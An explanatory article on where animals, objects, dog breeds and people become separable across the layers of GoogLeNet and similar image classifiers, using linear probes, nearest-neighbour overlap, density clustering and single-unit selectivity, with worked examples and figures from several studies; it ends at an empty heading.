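# Where humans, animals and dogs become separable across the layers of GoogLeNet and similar image classifiers

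## What is GoogLeNet, and how is a category located in it?

GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is an image classifier from 2014, a program that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each of 1,000 categories, such as Yorkshire terrier, strawberry and volleyball. A team of mostly Google researchers built it for the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, then the standard yearly contest in object recognition, and won. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the design. Newer networks have long outperformed it at classification, but researchers have studied the inside of few others as closely.

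GoogLeNet processes an image in stages, each of which produces a new set of numbers. It starts with pixel values, and no simple rule applied to these can tell a dog from a chair. It ends with 1,000 labelled outputs. Somewhere in between, animals become separable from objects, dogs from other animals, and one breed of dog from another. People are an odder case because almost none of the outputs are for them. Finding where these categories become separable requires knowing the network's layout and something about its training images, and defining "separable".

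### From pixels to 1,000 probabilities

A convolutional network treats an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Its first layer has a set of filters, each a small square of weights. A filter slides across the image, and at every position the network multiplies the pixel values under it by the weights and adds up the products. The result is a new grid, called a channel, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Researchers often call a whole channel a unit, since it holds a single feature computed at every position. Each later layer slides its own filters across the channels of the layer before it. After each convolution, GoogLeNet sets negative values to zero; without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. At several points in the network, a pooling layer shrinks the grid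 by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

Nobody designs the filters. Their weights start out random, and training adjusts them all, one batch of images at a time, to raise the probability of the correct class. Researchers then have to examine the trained network to find out what the filters match. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Google Research post announcing an article of the same name, lists the features in GoogLeNet from earlier to later layers as edges, textures, patterns and then parts of objects.

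GoogLeNet takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two conventional stages reduce the grid to 28 by 28 before the first Inception module. Each module runs four operations in parallel on the same input: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, a 5×5 convolution, and a pooling step followed by a 1×1 convolution. It then stacks the resulting channels into one block. Module 3a produces 64 channels from the 1×1 branch, 128 from the 3×3, 32 from the 5×5 and 32 from the pooling branch, for a total of 256. The different filter sizes detect patterns of different sizes, and extra 1×1 convolutions before the larger filters reduce the number of channels to save computation.

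GoogLeNet has nine modules. The grid sizes and channel counts below come from Szegedy and colleagues; the layer numbers and the last column are calculated from those figures.

| Stage | Layers (of 22) | Grid | Channels | Values per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First convolution | 1 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Second convolution stage | 2–3 | 56 × 56 | 192 | 602,112 |
| 3a | 4–5 | 28 × 28 | 256 | 200,704 |
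| 3b | 6–7 | 28 × 28 | 480 | 376,320 |
| 4a | 8–9 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| 4b | 10–11 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| 4c | 12–13 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| 4d | 14–15 | 14 × 14 | 528 | 103,488 |
| 4e | 16–17 | 14 × 14 | 832 | 163,072 |
| 5a | 18–19 | 7 × 7 | 832 | 40,768 |
| 5b | 20–21 | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Average pooling | – | 1 × 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Linear output layer | 22 | 1 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

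Module 3a is the first module, but three convolutional layers come before it, so a result at 3a is early but not close to the pixels. The grid gets coarser in later modules, with neighbouring positions 8 pixels apart in the 3 modules, 16 in the 4 modules and 32 in the 5 modules. After 5b, average pooling replaces each of the 1,024 channels with its mean over the 49 positions. The linear layer computes 1,000 scores as weighted sums of those means, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

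Module names vary between publications. Articles in the online journal Distill write mixed4a for 4a. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) numbers the modules in order, so its inception-6 is presumably 4d.

During training, GoogLeNet had two extra outputs, small auxiliary classifiers attached to 4a and 4d. Szegedy and colleagues added them because they were concerned that the training signal would weaken on its way back through so many layers. Each averaged patches of the grid, applied a 1×1 convolution with 128 channels and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, and predicted the same 1,000 classes as the main output. The training objective included each classifier's error with a weight of 0.3, and the team discarded both after training.

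The side branches may still have had a lasting effect on the network. In an ordinary classifier, the training objective applies directly only to the last layer, and Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe any separability in earlier layers as a by-product. In GoogLeNet, the objective also applied directly to modules 4a and 4d. If classes become unusually easy to tell apart around those modules, the side branches are one possible reason. Comparing GoogLeNet with a network of the same design but without side branches would test this.

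GoogLeNet's winning contest error rate of 6.67% came from averaging seven networks over 144 crops of each image. An image was counted as correct if the right class was among the five best guesses. One network with one crop had an error rate of 10.07%. Studies of the layers use a single network, one of several trained versions in circulation, so 10.07% is a better guide to the performance of what they examine.

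### The 1,000 classes

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by noun. The nouns come from WordNet, a database of English that arranges concepts in a tree in which a Yorkshire terrier is a dog, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. The ImageNet contest uses 1,000 of these nouns as classes. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers chose them so that none is an ancestor of another. Since "Yorkshire terrier" is a class, "dog" cannot be one. The version of the dataset in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and another 50 per class for validation. Each image has one label, whatever else is in the picture. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five labelling mistakes.

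Training does not use the tree. GoogLeNet gets the 1,000 classes as an unordered list, and when the picture shows a Siberian husky, training penalizes probability given to "Eskimo dog" as much as probability given to "teapot". So if the huskies end up near the Eskimo dogs inside the network, it is because the pictures are alike and not because of the labels.

The tree is useful afterwards for defining groups. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) counts 860 internal nodes above the 1,000 leaves, with seven groups at the top. Two of these, artefacts and animals, contain 95% of the images, in a 55 to 45 ratio. This near-even split is why "animal or object?" is such a common first test.

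Dog breeds make up 12% of all classes and somewhat more than a quarter of the animal classes. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test how well classifiers handled fine distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. Hawranke and Scherffig, in an essay on the dog-filled pictures that Google's DeepDream program generated, add that five of the ten classes with the most images are dogs. This probably matters little, because no class exceeds 1,300 images and the average is 1,281, so dogs' large share of the training images comes from the number of breeds.

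*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) lists only three classes that name people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But it also reports at least one face in 17% of the images.

### Linear probes

An image's activation vector at a layer is the list of all the values the layer produces for that image. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per value. Two groups of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary divides them, meaning that there are weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for every activation vector h in one group and negative for every one in the other. Real categories rarely divide perfectly, so a claim that dogs are separable at some layer means little without a method and an accuracy.

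The usual method is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio freeze the network, collect the activation vectors h of one layer, and train a classifier softmax(Wh + b) to predict the labels from them, where W has one row of weights for each class. Training a probe on each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, and the category can be called separable at the layer where the curve passes a chosen level. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a false optimum, and a low score is unlikely to be an accident of the fitting.

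The probe measures whether a weighted sum of a layer's values is enough to read off the category, not whether the layer contains the information at all. All the information the image holds about a dog is already in the pixels, and each layer computes its values only from the layer below, so it cannot hold more information about the image than that layer does. When probe accuracy rises with depth, the information has become easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the same picture. Both contain the same information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the picture.

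Size is a nuisance in practice. Module 3a produces 200,704 values per image, and a 1,000-class probe on all of them would need about 200 million weights, some 30 times as many as the whole of GoogLeNet. A probe that large can fit its training images by rote, so the only accuracy that counts is the one on images it did not train on. Alain and Bengio suggest either keeping a random subset of the values or averaging each channel over the grid. Averaging shrinks 3a to 256 numbers, but it throws away where in the picture a feature occurred. Two studies can probe the same layer of the same network and get different accuracies for this reason alone. (Their own measurements are on Inception v3 and ResNet-50, two later networks.)

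### One layer, three answers

A probe that predicts 1,000 classes can also measure how well a layer identifies dogs as a group. Alsallakh and colleagues train a linear classifier on one layer and then score it by group. An image counts as correct for a group if both its true class and its predicted class belong to that group. Group-level recall is the share of a group's images that are counted as correct.

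In an invented example, a probe at one layer classifies 100 photographs of dogs. It names the right breed for 40 of them, another breed for 45, another mammal for 10 and an object for 5. Recall from this single run is 40% for the breed, 85% for dogs (40 + 45) and 95% for mammals (85 + 10). With a threshold of 80% recall, the layer would count as separating mammals and dogs but not breeds; with a threshold of 90%, it would count as separating only mammals.

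On a fixed set of images, recall cannot fall as the group gets wider, because every image that counts for "dog" also counts for "mammal". The measure itself therefore accounts for part of any finding that broad groups separate earlier than narrow ones, but it does not determine the size of the gap or the depth at which it closes.

False alarms also don't lower recall. A probe that labeled every picture a dog would have 100% recall for dogs. Alsallakh and colleagues therefore pair recall with group-level precision, the share of the images assigned to a group that belong to it. If the invented probe had labeled 30 other pictures as dogs, in addition to the 85 dogs it labeled correctly, its precision for dogs would be 85 out of 115, or 74%.

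One can instead train a new probe on only two labels, such as animal and object. This is a different measurement from grouping a 1,000-way probe's answers into those labels afterwards. The two-label probe has only one boundary to find, so it may do better.

These percentages need to be compared with chance. Random guessing is right about half the time on a two-way split and 0.1% of the time across 1,000 classes, so 60% accuracy is only slightly better than chance for separating animals from objects but would be a strong result for the full set. Always answering "artefact" does slightly better than a coin toss, because artefacts make up 55% of the animal and artefact images. For group recall, a random choice among the 1,000 classes lands on some breed of dog 12% of the time and on some animal roughly 43% of the time. The invented probe's 40% for the breed is therefore 400 times chance, and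 its 85% for dogs is about seven times chance. Subtracting the chance level from the accuracy and dividing by one minus the chance level gives a corrected score, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 75% on an even two-way split then scores 0.5.

Low accuracy can also mislead, because it may still be well above chance. Alain and Bengio's probe on the raw input of ResNet-50 misclassified 99% of the validation images, but getting about 1% right is still ten times chance. If they averaged each channel of the input, as they did elsewhere in that network, the probe used only three numbers, the image's mean red, green and blue values.

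Random guessing may be too low a baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Some of a probe's accuracy at a shallow layer may therefore not come from training the network.

### Neighbours and clusters

A second family of methods measures distances between activation vectors and needs no trained classifier. For every image, Doimo finds the 30 others with the closest activation vectors and calculates the fraction that share its class. The average of these fractions, called the neighbourhood overlap, shows whether images of the same category lie near one another in the layer's unmodified activations. Doimo's sample has 300 classes with 300 images each, so a random arrangement would give an overlap of about 0.3%.

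Comparing nearest neighbours is usually a harder test than a probe. Ordinary distance gives no extra weight to the units relevant to a category, whereas a probe can put nearly all its weight on them. A probe can therefore easily detect a category that shows up in only a few units, even when the nearest neighbours don't reveal it. If dogs become separable at a later layer by nearest neighbours than by a probe, the two results don't necessarily conflict.

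Doimo also searches for clusters without using category labels. The method estimates how crowded the space is around each point from the distances to its nearest neighbours, and takes the local maxima of crowding as candidate peaks. It assigns every other point to the same peak as its nearest neighbour in a more crowded spot, and merges two peaks if the dip between them is too shallow to distinguish from sampling noise. The resulting clusters are then compared with the labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings match and about 0 when one of them is random. This shows whether the method finds a division such as animals or dogs without being told to look for it.

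### Single units

Probes and distances use a whole layer. Selectivity asks whether one unit, taken alone, responds to one category and not to the rest. A common index comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). Average the unit's activity over the images of each class, take the highest of these class averages, μ_max, and the mean over all the other classes, μ_rest, and compute

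(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit scores 0 if its average activation is the same for every class, and 1 if it is active for only one class. For a convolutional network, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) first averages each channel over all its positions, so each image contributes one number per channel.

Both papers warn that a unit with a little information about many classes scores low. This is a serious problem for groups like "animal". A perfect animal unit, equally active for about 430 animal classes and inactive for everything else, would score only about 0.40, because hundreds of other animal classes share its highest average.

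The index can also be too high. Suppose another unit switches on for 40 of the 50 validation images of one class and for 1% of the other 49,950. Its index is 0.98, even though only 40 of the roughly 540 images that switch it on belong to the class. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures on units of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, and then of GoogLeNet and VGG-16. The measures disagreed, and the index based on class averages was among those that gave misleadingly high values. The paper favours signal-detection measures, which account for misses and false alarms.

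Alsallakh and colleagues score a unit's response to a group of images by dividing the lower quartile of its responses to images in the group by the upper quartile of its responses to all other images. For dogs, a score above 1 means that three quarters of the dog pictures activate the unit more strongly than three quarters of all other pictures do. This is a sensible way to rank units, but a high-scoring unit can still produce many false positives when the group is small.

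Feature visualisation is used to find out what in a dog picture activates a unit, which these scores don't measure. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a method that optimises an image, starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to increase a chosen unit's activity until a pattern emerges. Its appendix shows the results for GoogLeNet from 3a to 5b. Looking through real photographs that activate the unit is simpler, but it is harder to separate what causes the activation from what tends to appear alongside it. Without constraints, optimisation produces high-frequency noise, so researchers add penalties or small random shifts to keep the image natural, and those choices affect what appears.

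A single visualisation can also suggest the wrong category. The plain visualisation of unit 143 in layer 4a looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. In a set of visualisations made to differ from one another, some show fur texture without the eyes. One of the photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon.

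## At what depth can a linear probe tell animals from objects, and one dog breed from another?

Linear probes can separate natural objects from artefacts at an early layer of an image classifier, but separating one dog breed from another takes a much deeper layer. Alsallakh and colleagues reported this in a 2017 study of AlexNet and GoogLeNet. They gave no accuracies for individual layers, so it is unclear which GoogLeNet module counts as early. Other researchers have measured probe accuracy layer by layer in related networks, where even the broad groups seem to separate more gradually.

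### Mistakes at the output

Alsallakh and colleagues first examined the output of publicly available pretrained networks, drawing up confusion matrices from their predictions on ImageNet's validation images. A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the images with that combination. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and all other cells count mistakes. The team's program, Blocks, puts similar classes next to each other and shows the matrix beside the class hierarchy.

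With the classes in this order, more than 98% of the mistakes fell into two large blocks, one of natural objects, such as plants and animals, and one of artefacts, such as vehicles and devices. Smaller blocks inside these two held most of the remaining structure. Sorting the classes by the WordNet tree gave the same grouping.

If a network's errors were random, only about half would stay in the correct block, because the two blocks are similar in size. AlexNet misclassifies 42.6% of the validation images. If 98% of those errors stay in the correct block, fewer than 0.9% of all images are assigned to the wrong one. The finished network therefore separates natural objects from artefacts with over 99% accuracy, even though nobody trained it on that distinction. That accuracy is a demanding standard for a probe on an early layer.

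The split counts plants as natural, so it is not quite a split between animals and objects. When the network mistakes a mushroom for a dog, the error stays within the same block.

### Probes on single layers

To find out where in the network this separation arises, the team applied linear probes to single layers and coloured every group in the class hierarchy by its group-level recall. Early layers already separated the high-level groups almost as well as the output layer, but separating narrower groups required features from deeper layers.

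This result is probably for AlexNet. Alsallakh and colleagues describe the probes right after an account of AlexNet's training, in which the broad groups also separated first, and they name no other network for the general finding. They don't define "early". The best hint is a later experiment in which they retrained AlexNet to predict groups at its convolutional layers. For each layer they chose the groups that its features separated best, and for the first layer they chose only three broad ones.

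High recall can hide false alarms, but much less so when the two groups being separated cover nearly all the images. Every artefact that a probe wrongly calls an animal lowers its recall for artefacts, so if recall is high for both groups, false alarms must be rare. A probe could raise its recall for a small group such as dogs by labelling wolves and foxes as dogs too, and the colours in the hierarchy would barely show these errors.

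The team's findings about dogs concern AlexNet's final predictions. The network could separate dogs from other classes but often confused certain breeds with each other. GoogLeNet was more accurate on such similar classes. This fits the argument by Szegedy and colleagues that telling similar classes apart takes additional convolutional layers, but the comparison doesn't isolate depth because GoogLeNet also differs from AlexNet in its parallel filters and auxiliary classifiers.

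Evidence on dog breeds at each depth comes from a ResNet, a later type of network than GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. *SVCCA* (2017) introduces a method for comparing layers through correlations, and one of its experiments measures how strongly each layer correlates with the network's output score for a class. The five classes were fire truck and two pairs of dog breeds, one of similar terriers and the other of husky and Eskimo dog. The correlation for fire truck rose at much earlier layers than those for the dogs, and the two curves within each pair of breeds stayed very close together throughout.

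The early rise for fire truck fits with objects separating from dogs before breeds separate from each other, but fire truck is only one object, and an unusually colourful one. The husky and Eskimo dog curves are close, but that is limited evidence that the layer doesn't separate the two breeds, because two classes can correlate equally strongly with a layer through different combinations of its units. A probe trained to distinguish huskies from Eskimo dogs would show whether they are separable at that layer.

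A fire truck may become recognisable early because red can already be detected in the early layers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) provides some evidence for this. Its experiments used linear classifiers on GoogLeNet and Inception v3 to detect concepts outside the 1,000 classes, including colours, textures, objects and people. Accuracy for colours was high at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose with depth. The experiments also confirmed that red matters to the networks' fire-engine class.

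These concept probes are among the few linear probes on GoogLeNet itself, and they show the expected order, with simple concepts becoming separable in earlier layers than complex ones. They did not test animals against objects. Overfitting was a serious risk because each probe took a whole layer as input and some concepts had as few as 30 pictures. The researchers measured accuracy on a held-out set one third the size of the training set, and they regard the results as lower bounds.

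### Single units in modules 3a and 4d

The clearest comparison of depths within GoogLeNet concerns single units and a group of artefacts, the wheeled vehicles in the class hierarchy. Alsallakh and colleagues ranked the units of two modules, inception-1 and inception-6 (presumably 3a and 4d), by their relevance to this group. To score a unit, they summed each of its responses over all positions, then divided the lower quartile of these sums inside the group by the upper quartile outside it.

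Using quartiles keeps a few extreme pictures from deciding the result. It also requires a unit to respond to nearly the whole group. If a unit responded to cars and trucks but stayed at zero for bicycles, and bicycles made up more than a quarter of the group's pictures, its lower quartile and its score would both be zero.

In 3a, no unit responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, and the units could distinguish only higher-level groups. In 4d, the most relevant units separated wheeled vehicles from the other classes. The change must therefore happen somewhere between layers 4–5 and layers 14–15 of the network's 22, and comparing only two modules can't narrow that range. The auxiliary classifier at 4d may also have contributed to the difference.

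A linear probe might still detect vehicles in 3a, even though the layer has no vehicle unit, because a probe can combine many units, none of which represents the category alone. In the same study, the four units in inception-6 most relevant to strawberries responded to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps, and natural objects with a triangular shape. Together they pick out a strawberry fairly well, but a search for a single strawberry unit would have found nothing. The team also found no unit that clearly distinguished devices from everything else, and suggested that the network develops features for the individual classes instead.

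Units that respond to a group often detect a feature such as pose rather than the category itself. Some units that responded strongly to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, because they detected a pose that the two groups share. Combinations of shape and pose distinguished birds, mammals and insects, while distinguishing fish depended partly on the background.

### Error rates by depth in ResNet-50 and Inception v3

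Alain and Bengio report the numbers missing from the Blocks study, but for two later networks and only for the full set of 1,000 classes. One of the networks, ResNet-50, consists largely of 16 residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. Using published weights, they averaged each channel over its grid after every addition and attached a probe to the result. The table shows the share of validation images each probe misclassified.

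| Residual blocks | Values per image after averaging | Probe error, block by block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 256 | 94%, 89%, 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87%, 82%, 79%, 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77%, 69%, 67%, 62%, 57%, 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41%, 39%, 31% |

At block 8, halfway through the network, the probe classifies only 23% of the images correctly. Accuracy rises by another 46 percentage points in the second half. Most of the 1,000 classes have close relatives among the others, so accuracy here mainly measures fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and the late rise is consistent with the claim that these take deep layers. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the wrong answers at block 8 were in the right broad category. Grouping the same probes' predictions by the class hierarchy, as the Blocks study did, would have shown this.

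The deeper probes also had more input values, which could explain some of the improvement. But the error fell by only one point when the number of values doubled from 256 to 512 between blocks 3 and 4, and it rose by one point when the number doubled again between blocks 7 and 8. From block 8 to block 13, the number stayed at 1,024 and the error fell by 26 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the features themselves.

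For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 randomly chosen values at each of 17 points in the network. This treats the layers unequally, since a layer with 4,000 values keeps a quarter of them, while one with 426,320 keeps about one in 426. They acknowledge finding no simple, fair solution, but point out that 13 of the 17 layers had more than 100,000 values, which makes most of the comparisons reasonable.

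They repeated the measurement at four moments during two weeks of training. At first, every probe was wrong on essentially all images. The errors then shrank, and by the last measurement they fell smoothly from the early layers to the late ones. The results appear as colours on a diagram of the network, which shows the order of the layers more clearly than the size of the differences.

Inception v3 also has an auxiliary classifier. Alain and Bengio found that it performed slightly better than the main output during the first part of training, but they caution that this may not hold at the end. The difference could be larger or smaller in GoogLeNet.

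Alain and Bengio conclude from these experiments that linear separability increases monotonically with depth, meaning that it never falls from one layer to the next. In places they write "almost perfectly monotonic", which is more accurate, because block 8 of ResNet-50 is a small exception and their small network for handwritten digits had another. They found the regularity surprising because separability in the earlier layers is only a by-product of training.

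### Classes that get worse near the output

At least two classes, "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar", appear to be exceptions to this rule in GoogLeNet. Alsallakh and colleagues found that GoogLeNet was less accurate than AlexNet on these classes, and that classifying their images from GoogLeNet's intermediate features was more accurate than using its final output. Their explanation is that such images consist of simple features and gain nothing from a deep network. They suggest that networks should classify different classes at different layers.

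This is compatible with what Alain and Bengio measured, because their curves are averages over 1,000 classes, and average separability can rise at every layer while some classes peak early. If two classes each lost 20 percentage points between an intermediate layer and the output, overall accuracy would fall by 0.04 points, too little to appear in a table of whole percentages.

The reliability of the two exceptions is hard to judge because the Blocks study gives neither the accuracies nor the layer, and ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. For a class with 50% accuracy, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so a few of the 1,000 classes should score better at an intermediate layer by chance. AlexNet's better results on the same two classes are not independent support, because both comparisons use the same GoogLeNet predictions. If GoogLeNet did poorly on those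 images by chance, it would score worse in both comparisons.

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, found that reversals are common for individual images. They studied VGG-16, ResNet-56, a Wide ResNet and a MobileNet, and attached six classifiers to each network at points between 15% and 90% of the way through its computation. In the version closest to ordinary probing, they froze the network and trained only these classifiers, each a single linear layer on pooled features. For up to about half of a network's errors, an internal classifier had already given the right answer.

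That number partly reflects lucky guesses, since six internal classifiers each get a chance at every image. It also leaves out the images that the early classifiers get wrong and the output gets right. Overall accuracy includes changes in both directions. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, only VGG-16 had an internal classifier that beat the network's output, with 59.3% against 58.6%. In the other three networks, the best internal classifier was between 1.0 and 5.7 points worse than the output. In all four, the best internal classifier was the last of the six. So average accuracy rises with depth, or very nearly does, even though many individual images go from right to wrong.

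Kaya and colleagues also recorded which classifier came closest to 80% of the output's accuracy. In VGG-16 and MobileNet it was the third, at about 45% of the computation. In the Wide ResNet it was the fifth, at about 75%. The same relative depth can therefore correspond to quite different shares of the final accuracy in two networks, which is a reason not to translate a position in ResNet-50 directly into a GoogLeNet module.

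Larger exceptions appear in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed pretrained transformers on a range of image classification tasks and found that intermediate layers often did better than the last one. They attribute this mainly to differences between the images used for pretraining and those in the new task. Alain and Bengio probed for ImageNet classes in networks trained on ImageNet, so there was no such difference. The steady rise they found may not hold for other kinds of images, such as drawings of dogs.

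The best place to attach the probe also varied within a layer. Odonnat and colleagues got the best results by probing inside a transformer block's feedforward part when the images differed strongly from the pretraining data, and at the output of its attention part when they differed little. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that choosing both the component and the layer improved accuracy substantially more than choosing the layer alone. GoogLeNet has no attention, but a researcher could probe the four branches of an Inception module separately before they are joined, and might well get four different results at the same depth.

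### Animal or no animal

Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016), in *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?*, trained probes on pretrained versions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 to tell animals from non-animals. They compared the probes with people who saw each picture for 50 milliseconds.

To remove easy cues, the researchers converted the ImageNet test pictures to greyscale, normalised their brightness, and excluded any that showed an animal or object on a white background. They also inspected every picture by hand and removed those that were mislabelled or contained humans, about 17% of the total. Half of the final pictures showed animals, split evenly between mammals and other animals. The other half showed artificial objects and natural scenes in equal numbers, so a network could not succeed just by detecting nature.

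The probe was a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups. The team trained one on each layer with 80,000 ImageNet images, using a random sample of 4,096 values for convolutional layers. Accuracy rose almost linearly with depth in all three networks. At the top layer of VGG-16 it reached 95.0%, or 97.0% after they fine-tuned the network for the task, compared with 77.4% for people.

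A nearly straight rise is hard to reconcile with the Blocks finding that early layers do almost as well as the output on broad groups, which would predict a quick climb followed by a plateau. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Eberhardt and colleagues removed colour and counted natural scenes as non-animal, whereas the Blocks study's natural block included plants and geological formations. Eberhardt and colleagues' sampling also put early layers at a disadvantage, because the probe used only about one in 800 of the roughly 3.2 million values VGG-16's first layer produces per image, but all 4,096 values at the fully connected layers near the output. The Blocks study's "close to the output layer" is also a verbal judgement from coloured diagrams. For animals against everything else, the gradual curve is the better-documented result.

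For every picture, Eberhardt and colleagues also compared the probe's confidence with the share of people who had answered correctly. Confidence was the distance of the picture's activation vector from the probe's boundary, negative if the picture was on the wrong side. The two measures ranked the pictures most similarly at intermediate layers, and the agreement began to fall at about 70% of the network's depth. In the fine-tuned VGG-16, the decline started after conv5_2, the twelfth of its 16 layers. The networks did better than people on snakes, worms, camouflaged animals and animals in unusual surroundings, but worse on typical views, such as a cat looking straight at the camera.

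The team suggests that people rely on features of intermediate complexity when they have to categorise quickly. An intermediate layer might also agree better with people simply because its probe makes about as many mistakes as they do. A control experiment is some evidence against this second explanation. When people had one second to respond instead of half a second, their accuracy rose from 74% to 84%, but the pattern of agreement across layers stayed much the same. The decline in agreement in the later layers doesn't mean that animals become harder to separate there, because the probe's accuracy kept rising over the same layers.

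### How much depends on the probe

These studies used different linear classifiers, which could explain some of their disagreement about depth. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, compared three kinds of linear classifier on the same layers of DINOv3, a vision transformer they had fine-tuned to recognise individual gorillas. They probed each layer for the gorillas' sex and age, using 45,232 images, and tested the probes on gorillas left out of both the fine-tuning and the probe training.

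Two of the probes, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, learn their weights by optimisation. Logistic regression is the two-class version of Alain and Bengio's probe, and Eberhardt's team used the support vector machine. The third probe, difference-in-means, needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation vector of one group from that of the other and scores each image by how far it lies in the resulting direction.

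Nolting and colleagues measured the probes' performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Logistic regression and the support vector machine performed almost identically at every layer. Both peaked at about 0.91 for sex, while difference-in-means peaked at 0.77. Eberhardt's team also found that logistic regression and their support vector machine gave similar results on AlexNet and the VGG networks, so the choice between these two probes probably matters little for GoogLeNet either.

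Difference-in-means does worse than logistic regression because it ignores the spread within each group. If two groups have the same roughly bell-shaped spread around their means, described by a covariance matrix Σ, the best linear direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two means. Difference-in-means leaves out Σ⁻¹, so a value that varies widely within both groups can outweigh one that differs slightly but reliably between them. Logistic regression can learn to give the reliable value more weight.

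The choice of probing method can change the depth at which a distinction counts as separable. If sex counts as separable once the AUROC passes 0.8, the gorilla network reaches that level in its later layers with logistic regression but never with difference-in-means.

Optimised probes overfit the training images. They reached an AUROC of 1.00 on those images, meaning that a flat boundary could separate the two groups perfectly, but the best result on unfamiliar gorillas was 0.91. Researchers usually limit overfitting with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, but in the second half of the network, changing the strength of the penalty moved the AUROC by only 0.008 on average. Even probes trained on just 46 images, one for each gorilla, separated the sexes well in the middle and late layers.

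The sex of a gorilla is a fine distinction within one species, more like a dog breed than like the difference between a dog and a chair, and DINOv3 is a very different network from GoogLeNet. The results are still relevant to early layers, where stronger regularisation visibly lowered the AUROC because the category was only weakly present and the penalty kept the probe from using that weak signal. Low accuracy at GoogLeNet's 3a could therefore come from the probe's settings, and a researcher would need to try several penalties before concluding that a category isn't linearly separable there.

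## Do the categories form clusters of their own?

In the image classifiers that researchers have checked for clusters, animals and artefacts form two rough clusters somewhere past the middle of the network, and single classes form clusters only near the output. The most detailed evidence comes from ResNet152, which has about seven times as many layers as GoogLeNet. For GoogLeNet, Doimo measured only how often neighbouring images share a class, which also rises late. Linear probes do better than chance in much earlier layers. These findings are compatible because a probe needs only a boundary between two groups, while a cluster also needs a gap around it.

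### A boundary without a gap

Suppose a layer has two units and is shown 2,000 images, half of animals and half of objects. The first unit responds to brightness, and its values spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. The second unit's values spread evenly from 0 to 0.1 for objects and from 0.1 to 0.2 for animals. A probe could separate the groups with 100% accuracy using a straight line at 0.1. On a plot, though, the images fill one long, thin strip. The 30 nearest neighbours of a typical animal span about 1.5 on the brightness scale, and about half of them are objects.

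Multiplying the second unit's values by 100 makes the strip 20 units wide. An image's 30 nearest neighbours then fit into a circle with a radius of about 3, and on average more than 90% of them belong to the image's own group. The images still form no clusters, because they fill the wider strip just as evenly. Clusters appear only if the two halves move apart and leave an empty band between them.

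A probe could reach 100% accuracy in all three cases, because it can reweight the units. Doimo points out that rotating the activation vectors leaves the neighbourhood overlap unchanged, but stretching them in one direction can change it.

### How deep a dip has to be

Doimo's clustering method looks for dips in density between groups of images. It estimates the density around image i as

ρᵢ = k / (N ω_d rᵢᵈ),

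where N is the number of images, rᵢ is the distance from image i to its k-th nearest neighbour (k = 30), and ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The exponent d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the images vary. It is typically between 10 and 100, even in layers with around 100,000 values.

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, the paper behind this chapter of the thesis, merge two peaks if

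log ρ_peak − log ρ_dip < 2Z √((4k + 2) / (k(k + 1))),

where ρ_dip is the highest density on the border between the peaks and Z sets the level of confidence. With k = 30 and the thesis's value of Z = 1.6, a peak has to be about 3.2 times as dense as the dip to count as a separate cluster.

The 90,000 images came from 300 classes in ImageNet's training set. The networks were trained on these images and their labels, so the clusters near the output may be tidier than they would be for new images.

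### Neighbours in GoogLeNet

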